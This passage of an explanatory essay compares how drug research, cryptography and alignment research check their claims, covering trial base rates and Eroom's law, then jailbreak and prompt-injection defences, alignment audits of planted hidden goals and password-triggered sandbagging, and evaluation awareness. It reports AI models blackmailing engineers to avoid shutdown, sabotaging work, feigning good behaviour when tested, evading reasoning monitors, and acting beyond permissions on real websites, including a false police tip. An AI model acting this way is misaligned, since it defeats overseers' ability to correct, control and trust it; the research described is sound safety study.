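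Some of the later trials may have missed real benefits. In one trial of niacin, a vitamin that raises "good" cholesterol, the placebo contained a little niacin so that it would cause the same flushing and patients could not tell which treatment they were getting. *Niacin Alternatives for Dyslipidemia* argues that this narrowed the difference between the groups too much for the trial to detect a likely benefit.

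Registration probably contributed to the fall, but nobody can say how much, because all the trials after the date were registered and none of the earlier ones were. Very large trials elsewhere in medicine also tend to have disappointing results. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that only 33 of 120 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome, and that the very large trials generally had less favourable results than the smaller trials before them.

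### What a promising result is worth

Developers also know how often earlier drugs succeeded and can use these base rates to judge a new result. The table gives the share of drugs that pass each stage, according to FDA figures quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* and a count for 2011–2020 by BIO, the US biotechnology trade association.

| Stage | Main question | FDA | BIO |
|---|---|---|---|
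| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 70% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | 33% | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does it work in a large group of patients? | 25–30% | 58% |
| Review | Should the regulator approve it? | – | 91% |

The two sources differ most on Phase 3, but both imply that 6 to 8% of the drugs entering Phase 1 reach the end. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* gives a figure of about 10%.

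On BIO's figures, about 15% of drugs that enter Phase 2 eventually win approval. Suppose, then, that 150 of 1,000 such drugs really work. Suppose also that each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works and a 2.5% chance of favouring one that does not. The number of promising results will be

150 × 0.8 = 120 from drugs that work, and 850 × 0.025 ≈ 21 from drugs that do not.

A promising result then has an 85% chance of being right. But if investigators measure ten unrelated outcomes and report the best, a useless drug will look good 22% of the time, producing about 190 false successes. Even if all 150 working drugs also look good, a promising result has only a 44% chance of being right.

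In BIO's data, 52% of the drugs that passed Phase 2 were later approved. That is closer to the second case, although companies abandon some drugs that work for commercial reasons and take some into Phase 3 on weak evidence.

Laboratory results deserve even less confidence, because fewer of the ideas that biologists test there are right. If 1% are right and the experiments are as reliable as the cleaner trials in the example, about three-quarters of the positive results will be false, even if nobody makes a mistake. *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?* cites two drug companies' attempts to repeat published laboratory work. Bayer replicated about 25% of the studies it tried, and Amgen confirmed 6 of 53 prominent findings in cancer research. Low base rates could explain much of this, but nobody knows the true base rate.

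### Better tools and fewer drugs

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, a total fall of roughly 99%. Jack Scannell, who studies the economics of drug research, and his colleagues named this Eroom's law in 2012. The name reverses that of Moore's law, which describes how computer chips kept improving.

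Laboratory methods improved greatly over the same decades. According to *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s, and the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold after the mid-1990s. A research director could truthfully have reported faster and cheaper work year after year, while each dollar spent on research produced fewer and fewer drugs.

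The decline has since stopped. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, a recent interview with Lubroth, Scannell says that drugs per research dollar have been roughly flat since 2010.

Part of the decline comes from past success or deliberate choice. A new drug has to improve on the good, cheap drugs doctors already have, and regulators have demanded more evidence since the thalidomide disaster. Scannell does not think most people would want to return to how researchers treated patients in 1950. But he also blames companies for spending too freely when profits were high and overestimating how much the new laboratory tools would help.

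Drug developers spend most of their money on drugs that fail. In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimate that developing a successful drug cost an average of $173 million in 2000–2018, or $516 million including failures. Adding the cost of tying up capital for years brings the figure to $879 million. A company could therefore save a great deal by recognising bad drugs earlier.

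### Why a slightly better test can beat a much larger search

Scannell and Bosley explain the puzzle with a model of how companies choose drugs. Each candidate has one score on a laboratory test and another for how well it would work in people. The company develops only candidates that score above a threshold on the test, and a candidate succeeds if its human score is above a second threshold. The correlation between the two scores is the test's predictive validity. A value of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means its ranking is useless.

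If one candidate in 100 would succeed in people, the model gives these chances that a chosen candidate will succeed:

| Candidates tested for each one chosen | Correlation 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 12% | 34% | 52% |
| 100,000 | 7% | 15% | 46% | 67% |

With a correlation of 0.2, testing 100 times as many candidates raises the chance of success from 5% to 7%, while improving the correlation to 0.3 raises it to 8%. With a correlation of 0.5, an increase of 0.1 helps about as much as testing ten times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley think most people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 too small to notice. Testing more candidates does help when the test is good, so a company gains most by improving the test first.

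Adding more tests is a poor substitute for having a good one. In another of their examples, a tenth of all candidates would succeed and each test passes the top tenth. A company has to screen 14 candidates for each success if it uses one test that correlates 0.9 with human results, but 70 if it uses three tests that correlate 0.6 with human results and with one another. A second test can even make decisions worse if it mostly agrees with the first and predicts human results poorly.

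The model assumes that both scores follow a bell curve and that the correlation is the same for exceptional candidates as for ordinary ones. When Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions, the results were often but not always similar. Companies rarely know the correlation, because measuring it would require giving people many drugs that had failed in the laboratory.

The model shows that a small fall in validity could have cancelled large gains in speed, but it does not show that validity fell. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that it might have fallen because researchers use tests that predict human results well to find good treatments, then move on to other diseases. The diseases that remain would then be the ones with poor tests.

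Companies also have little reason to build better tests. Scannell recalls cancer researchers telling him that once they published early trial results, competitors could copy their choice of target without paying for the test that identified it. Managers can easily count the compounds their staff have screened, but they can only guess at the tests' validity.

### Do AI-discovered drugs do better?

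Jayatunga and colleagues examined 75 drugs from AI-focused companies that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 drugs with Phase 1 results had succeeded (about 87%), as had 4 of the 10 with Phase 2 results.

The Phase 1 figure is well above either of the ordinary rates in the table of trial phases. The Phase 2 figure shows very little. Even if AI made no difference and each drug had BIO's 29% chance of success, at least four of ten drugs would succeed about a third of the time. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that AI helps to design well-behaved molecules, which is mostly what Phase 1 tests, but not yet to choose the right biological target, which matters more in Phase 2. Critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* offer another explanation,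 that many of these drugs act on familiar biology, where safety problems are less likely with or without AI. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* also points out that many of the results came from the companies themselves.

The newer evidence is still thin. In September 2026, *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reported on a review that called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". By October no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

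Rentosertib, a drug for a deadly lung disease, has a better claim to the label. In a 12-week trial, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20, according to IntuitionLabs. However, only 18 patients took that dose, and the trial's primary outcome was safety. A larger, 52-week Phase 3 trial in China should be a much better test.

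All these drugs came from AI models that are several years old, so their results may underestimate what current models can do. Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that first build a realistic biological test and then use AI to run it on more candidates. But he warns that feeding AI data from poor tests "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

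## What happened when alignment researchers tried these methods?

Drug developers can eventually count deaths to find out whether a laboratory test was misleading, but alignment researchers have no similar check yet for the systems that worry them most. They have instead tried several of the other fields' methods, starting with published attacks.

### A decade of broken defences

In 2013 researchers showed that they could make an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Others proposed defences, and serious attacks defeated most of those they targeted. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini, who later worked on the seven-round AES attack, and David Wagner defeated ten methods of detecting altered pictures. The next year they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences from one leading conference, defeating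 six completely and one partly. In 2020 Carlini, Florian Tramèr and two colleagues defeated thirteen more.

Language models are open to two similar kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and gets the model to act against its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 recent defences against one or the other kind of attack and found all of them vulnerable. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites another study, by Zhan and colleagues, in which all eight defences against prompt injection failed.

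Attackers choose which defences to attack and may pick designs that look weak, so these counts are not failure rates for all defences. But eight out of eight and twelve out of twelve are much higher than the 48% of post-quantum entries that Bernstein counted as broken.

Cryptographers learned a lot from their broken ciphers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini and Tramèr, argue in *Position* that AI researchers have not learned even more from their own broken defences. They say progress has been slow even on the simplified image problem, partly because designers often tested their defences poorly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a common reason to study defences is to defend against a real adversary. A designer who tries only attacks that ignore the defence learns little about such an adversary.

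The image problem did at least have clear rules. An attacker could change each pixel by, say, at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made the field's problems harder in three ways:

- **Defining them.** Nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" answer, and attackers may type anything they like.
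- **Solving them.** With pictures, a computer can calculate which small changes will do the most damage. With text that works badly, and when they wrote, people still found better attacks by hand than programs did.
- **Evaluating them.** Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can then get a nearly perfect score and still miss whatever the judge misses. Companies also update their models without saying so, which makes results hard to repeat.

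The comparison with AES suggests a further reason. For 25 years cryptographers attacked the same ten-round cipher and measured their attacks in the same units, so they could track changes in its security margin. *The Attacker Moves Second* warns that its results are not necessarily comparable across defences, because researchers had no common way of evaluating those defences. And when the first serious attack defeats a whole defence, researchers have no remaining margin to track.

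Some researchers reply that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but think resistance to the best attacks has barely improved. Others say, fairly, that the field looks less successful only because it has moved from a toy problem to the real one. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating a real danger is useful even when nobody can define it precisely. But they recommend that researchers who want to understand attacks work on narrow, well-defined problems, where they can tell whether they are making progress.

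### Searching for a planted objective

Planted-flaw tests avoid some of these difficulties because the researchers know the right answer. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second program that scores their answers. In early 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever reward models rate highly, and not to admit it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. The fourth team was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data.

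People can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. A few months later, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that could take it repeatedly. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first idea. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Another agent held hundreds of probing conversations with test models and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to read many transcripts to confirm them. The 42% may be too high, because Anthropic used the same model to develop the agent and to score it.

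### Marks's proposal for a score

Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argued that these agents could give researchers a measure of progress. A researcher can give an agent a new auditing tool, rerun the tests and see whether the agent succeeds more often. People who design the structure of AI models already have such a measure, since they agree that a model is better if it predicts text better with the same amount of computation. Marks thinks that without such a number, alignment researchers struggle to tell which lines of work are making progress and defer too much to a few senior people.

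Marks did not think the score was ready to use. An appendix to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* says that researchers had only one high-quality model for open-ended audits. Building it had taken 8 to 12 person-months, though Marks thought he could now make another in 1.5 to 3. He also wanted tests on flaws that arose naturally. For example, auditors could examine the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users, to see whether they would have caught the problem.

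The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that a bad metric is worse than none. He argued that junior researchers in a young field should try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and that if they worked to raise a score, they would learn to improve someone else's proxy for it instead. Physicists just after Galileo, he said, could not have known which number to improve in order to reach later discoveries. Marks agreed that bad metrics do harm but said Ngo had not shown that this one was bad. Marks added that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, as physicists did in 1945 when they built an atomic bomb.

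Mathematicians' experience with prime gaps partly supports Ngo. They could keep lowering the bound without being misled, because they had proved that sieve methods could not lower it to 2. Auditors have no comparable proof, so they could not tell from a rising score whether they were getting closer to catching a dangerous model.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, liked the proposal but worried that the test models would differ from the cases that matter most. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so auditors can often expose them by testing how they behave in many situations. He doesn't expect this to work on the systems he fears. Fabien Roger, also an AI safety researcher, thought a method would usually either find a given flaw nearly every time or almost never find it. He would therefore put most of the effort into building test models that defeat every existing method,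 and cared less about a tool that raised an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%.

### How the planting changes the result

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of test models, which lets us check some of these worries. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and planted each in two ways, by training models either on sample conversations that showed the behaviour or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

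With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied fragments of text for the test model to continue, raised this to 58%. Another tool altered the test model's internal signals to make it more honest, but the success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the altered models reported faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

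The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models trained with documents, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. On models trained with conversations and given the tougher training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse than chat. If Sheshadri and colleagues had used only the first kind of model, they would have greatly overestimated their tools. Nobody knows which kind is more like a model whose flaw arose by accident. The researchers suspect that all their models may be too easy a test, because narrow training tends to leave clear traces.

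Roger's expectation also gets some support. One model was secretly hostile to AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, but in 14 or 15 with each of three tools.

Auditors have more trouble when someone designs the flaw to fool them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that deliberately do worse on a test than they could. A team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners made five models. Two underperformed unless the question included a password, and three were decoys that did not deliberately underperform but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors classified one of the five correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three decoys. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified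 two correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

Training an underperforming model on a single correct answer to a test question may still be useful, because it restored the model's full ability every time the auditors tried it. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform without having been deliberately trained to.

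*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier test. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. A researcher working with an auditing agent sorted all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, so the human was needed to catch the other two. The agent had noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts but left it out when it summarised about 2,100 of them.

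### Training a model for the test

Researchers also use test scores as surrogates for how a model will behave in the world. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes did things such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this. The table gives the results on three such dilemmas. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word.

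| What the model learned from | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well and discusses its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations in which an AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

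The last two kinds of training did equally well on the test. Kutasov and colleagues then compared the models on a separate automated audit covering many other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice did best, although it was trained on far less text, none of which put the AI itself in a dilemma.

The test score fails Prentice's standard for surrogates in drug trials. Two models had the same score, but knowing how each was trained would have helped predict their audit results. The audit is also a surrogate, though a broader one, so the advice may have done less good than it appears.

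Kutasov and colleagues point out that training a model on situations similar to a test is risky because it removes the warning sign but may leave the problem. Anthropic had already trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those it was trained on.

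In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods that improved scores on several public safety tests at once. Across ten kinds of failure, the best methods significantly reduced the failure they targeted. But an agent that can try hundreds of methods is also very good at finding one that improves only the score, so as researchers hand more of the work to AI, it becomes more important to have tests the agent has never seen.

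### Models that recognise a test

Patients in drug trials don't know whether they are taking the drug, but AI models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 commented on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. According to Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being evaluated. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes the system card's finding that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

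We can't plot these results on one graph, because they come from different tests at different companies. They are also probably underestimates, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

A made-up example shows how much this could distort a score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 1% of all tests. If its successor recognises 96%, that figure will drop to 0.2%, and the developer will report a fivefold improvement even though the new model misbehaves just as often in real use.

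There is little evidence so far that current models do this systematically, and Anthropic said that Sonnet 4.5's remarks did not undermine its judgement that the model was safe. But one of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained did reason this way. When an employee without the proper authority told it to release another AI model, it reasoned that the request might be a test, and that refusing would then win it trust and more freedom to do damage later. It refused, and an auditor who saw only its actions would have marked it as well behaved.

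Developers are trying to make their tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic researchers have proposed measuring how easily one can tell an audit transcript from a transcript of real use, and have tried giving the auditing agent materials from real use. This may help for a while, but researchers will have to keep making the tests more realistic as models get better at recognising them.

### Reporting incidents

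Real use provides evidence that tests cannot, and AI companies have begun to publish some of it. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. It found them by using AI to scan roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January.

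Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, but that rate isn't very useful for estimating risk. Like a count of near misses at an airport, it depends on how often a model had the opportunity to cause one. It is also a lower bound, because the scan may have missed some incidents. Anthropic could estimate how many it missed by planting known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the scan finds.

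In October 2026 Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

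Fortune and The Business Times covered the Philadelphia case, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Like most near misses, the tip did no harm, but the delay is still a bad sign because it shows that a Claude model could act on a public website for weeks without anyone at Anthropic noticing. The company deserves some credit for publishing a case that embarrassed it, but unlike an airline, it decided for itself what to look for, what counted as an incident and when to announce it.

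After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the systems it had permission to use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for the public, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

That is a large improvement on a realistic problem, but it is also a single score on a test built around a known failure, much like the one that misled people about Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, to explain how this evaluation related to the model's training and to warn that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

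## Which practices carry over to alignment research, and on what conditions?

Cryptographers learn something from a failed attack because the cipher stays the same, everyone agrees on what counts as a break, and the attackers want to find one. If any of these conditions were missing, they would learn much less. The other fields' practices also depend on conditions. Alignment researchers already meet some of these conditions and could meet others with effort, but three features of AI systems undermine several practices at once.

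### How AI systems differ from ciphers and drugs

AES has been the same cipher since 2001, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. A test of one model is evidence about the next only if the two are alike in the relevant ways, and a more capable model may fail in ways a weaker one could not. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* gives one reason. A language model first learns to imitate many kinds of character, and later training favours the characters that score well. A weak model would play a brilliant manipulator badly, so training would not favour that character, but a stronger model might play it well enough for training to favour it. A critic replied in the comments that the text models learn from contains no superintelligent characters, so producing one would take an enormous amount of further training.

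Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, accepts that new capabilities can bring new problems, but points out that researchers can then study the new systems directly, unless those systems can take over as soon as they exist.

Unlike a cipher, a model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thought this effect was still fairly small in late 2025. In *Alignment is not solved*, he reports that Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being evaluated. The finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. If its awareness had been hiding a lot of bad behaviour, we would expect more of it to appear once the awareness fell. Other changes during training could have masked such an increase, though, and Leike says he can't speak for other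 companies' models.

Finally, some failures may allow no second attempt. After the two 737 MAX crashes, regulators grounded the aircraft and Boeing changed MCAS, but nobody could safely give a superintelligent system a real opportunity to take control to see whether it would. Carlsmith still thinks experiments can be useful. Without handing his acquaintance Bob a butcher's knife, he can be quite confident that Bob wouldn't stab him with it. But that confidence rests partly on how other people have behaved with knives, and nobody has comparable experience with very powerful AI.

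Hubinger worries that a misaligned model could be dangerous even if it were unable to take over, because developers will probably use it to help design its successor. It could align the successor with its own goals and leave any takeover to later models. Developers might not discover the original failure until they could no longer undo it.

### Do developers already get real feedback?

Others think developers will have many chances to learn. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes the reviewer Collier's argument that people will get more than one chance to get alignment right if AI progress is continuous, even if it is fast. Hubinger's critic similarly argues that developers can use what they learn from a model's misbehavior to build the next model, as engineers do after a bridge falls.

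Leike offers evidence that this is happening. Over six months in 2025, Anthropic's models improved greatly on its automated audits, and fairly simple changes to their training corrected serious problems. He thinks developers don't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they have a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. In his view, they can check its work because they work in the same field.

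One of Leike's examples is weaker than it looks, because the feedback was real but covered less than the score suggested. He says that misbehaviour in the blackmail-style dilemmas fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there, but Kutasov and colleagues found that the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations. Leike also says that Anthropic had made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria for success. He expects that once people cannot understand what models are doing, improving them will feel like raising a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

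Hubinger agrees that current models are quite well aligned, and he puts the chance of catastrophe from each of the dangers he describes below 50%. But he argues that the failures found so far were easy to verify. For example, many models wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning. Since he wrote, AI has begun to produce important work that people trust before anyone has read it, such as the Lean code that Alpöge released in November 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A proof checker could check that code, but alignment researchers have no comparable tool.

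The disagreement is partly about which side bears the burden of proof. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that today's alignment work, with help from AI and perhaps some extra time, will be insufficient, and another commenter asks why anyone should be confident that it will be sufficient. Gradual progress helps developers only if they can recognise each model's failures before they rely on that model to build or judge the next one. In 2025 they could recognise most failures in time, but that is weak evidence that they will be able to do so with models that are much better at hiding their failures.

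### The practices compared

| Practice | What it needs | Does alignment research have it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public attack | A fixed target, a sharp definition of a break and motivated attackers | It has the attackers | Usable after changes: freeze a model and define a break in advance |
| Margins | A scale on which distance means something | No | Not usable |
| Partial results | A precisely stated goal | No | Not usable |
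| Barrier results | A precisely defined class of methods | Occasionally | Usable after changes: define the methods exactly |
| Convergence | Independent judges | Rarely | Usable after changes: collect separate verdicts from people and models with different backgrounds |
| Failure-free testing | Future use that resembles the test | For common failures in everyday use | Usable now for those failures only |
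| Precursors | A definition, a denominator and a duty to act | Developers can count opportunities | Usable after changes: share definitions and require a response |
| Surrogates | Past cases in which people also saw the true outcome | For harms that show up in ordinary use | Usable after changes: compare scores with later behaviour across many models |
| Planted-flaw tests | Flaws that resemble real ones | Partly | Usable now, if researchers plant flaws in several ways |
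| Preregistration and base rates | Discipline and a public record | Yes | Usable now |

**Public attack.** The main obstacle to useful public attacks is vague definitions, which no cryptographer could rely on to claim a break. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reviewed research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. One study reported that AI models hacked chess games against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which is clearly hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, so a model that simply plays badly can look like it is scheming.

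**Margins.** A cryptographer who has broken seven of AES's ten rounds knows what the other three are, but alignment researchers can't agree on how to measure the distance between one model and the next. Hubinger argues, citing METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete, that capabilities grow exponentially, so each new model is further ahead of the one that helps to oversee it. A commenter replied that one could equally well plot the logarithm of those lengths, which rises in a straight line and shows a constant gap. Researchers can't tell from the data which scale tracks the difficulty of oversight. They can record how many hours skilled attackers need to defeat a safeguard, but that number may fall sharply once someone automates the attack.

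**Partial and barrier results.** Some alignment researchers compare their work to curing a disease that has not appeared yet, when nobody can collect data on it or test drugs. They argue that the field therefore needs several unusual ways of gaining knowledge, and they look to theoretical computer science for some of them. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, for example, holds that an AI's capability and aims can vary independently. If that is true, nobody can infer that a very capable system will have good aims just because it understands what people want.

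Bostrom's thesis is somewhat like the barriers around P versus NP, because it gives people a reason to stop relying on one kind of argument. But Baker, Gill and Solovay proved their barrier, while Bostrom's thesis is a philosophical claim with exceptions that he admits. A vague barrier can rule out too much or too little. Using partial results to judge progress is even harder to carry over to alignment, because no one has stated the goal of alignment precisely enough to say which theorems are weaker versions of it.

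**Convergence.** According to Summerfield and colleagues, a small set of overlapping authors from a close-knit community wrote most of the papers claiming that models scheme. They may well be right, but ten papers from that group are worth less than ten from unconnected ones. AI researchers make this problem worse if they are copies of the same model. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all find the next model safe and that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten mislead would be

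0.2^10 ≈ 1 in 10 million.

But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and all ten papers mislead when it is, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 10%. Adding another hundred papers based on the same theory would not bring that chance below 10%.

**Failure-free testing.** Developers can run far more tests than aircraft makers can. If a model completes 100,000 realistic conversations without a certain failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 failures. That limit is useful for rude answers but much less reassuring for help with a dangerous weapon. The calculation fails if users search for the rare conversation that causes the failure, or if the model behaves better because it recognises the test.

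**Precursors and surrogates.** Unlike the FAA, AI companies can log every occasion on which a model could have done something forbidden, which gives them a denominator for incident rates. They still need a shared definition of an incident and someone with the power to demand a response. The same logs could help validate surrogates. A group of developers could take 30 past models and check whether those with better audit scores later caused fewer incidents in real use. They would have to keep the audit out of training. Carlsmith stresses that using a test to check a model is very different from training the model on it. Comparing past models would not help with harms that nobody has seen yet.

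Researchers can create some of the missing ground truth themselves. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments. He also proposes asking physicists from outside string theory to work with an AI to reproduce recent string theory results that were not in the AI's training data. Such tests measure how well people can judge work that is beyond them. However, a planted error may be easier to find than one the whole field has believed for years.

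### Judging the work or trusting its source

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation of research. A reader can evaluate the output of a string theory textbook by following its arguments, or evaluate the process behind it by checking who wrote it and how others reviewed it.

Most judgements rely on both the work itself and what is known about whoever produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because the story is detailed and consistent, but this is good evidence only if Bob couldn't have invented such a story, and a superintelligent Bob could. Likewise, a manager reviewing a program may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss flaws the employee deliberately hid. So people who read an AI's research also need to know something about the AI.

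How much they need to know depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith describes three kinds:

- In some work, researchers mainly try to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text.
- In what he calls normal science, they can test ideas by experiment or check them mathematically, as in physics and biology.
- In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

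He thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging normal science and a much weaker record of judging conceptual research. The sciences also differ from one another. Neuroscientists have limited access to living brains, economists often cannot run controlled experiments, and physicists struggle to settle disputes about theories that make no testable predictions.

On this comparison, a lot of alignment research looks promising. Researchers can inspect every number inside a model, change it and repeat the experiment within hours, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Carlsmith therefore hopes to automate experimental alignment research and use it to improve ways of judging other alignment work, such as working out which dangers to worry about and combining many results into an overall case that a model is safe. He thinks developers will need more conceptual work to build a safe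 superintelligence, but perhaps not much more to build an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers.

Where people can't judge the output, Carlsmith suggests studying how a model's good behaviour carries over to harder work. Researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and see whether it remains reliable on harder ones that they can still check. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on problems they can't check. He concedes that this fails if the model is deliberately misleading them.

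Critics reply that conceptual mistakes also occur in work that looks measurable. One critic looked up how quickly brain cells reabsorb certain chemical signals and found two answers, about one millisecond and about ten. He suspects that the shorter figure is the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between the cells. If so, repeating the experiment would give one millisecond every time, and the mistake would go unnoticed until somebody asked what the experiment was measuring.

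Carlsmith answers that he classifies research by how people can check it, not by the thinking it requires. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, and biologists could probably test the suspicion about the chemical too. The critic has a stronger rejoinder, which is that people can usually check whether an AI is right when it points out a missing idea, but they can't verify its report that nothing is missing, the same difficulty cryptographers face.

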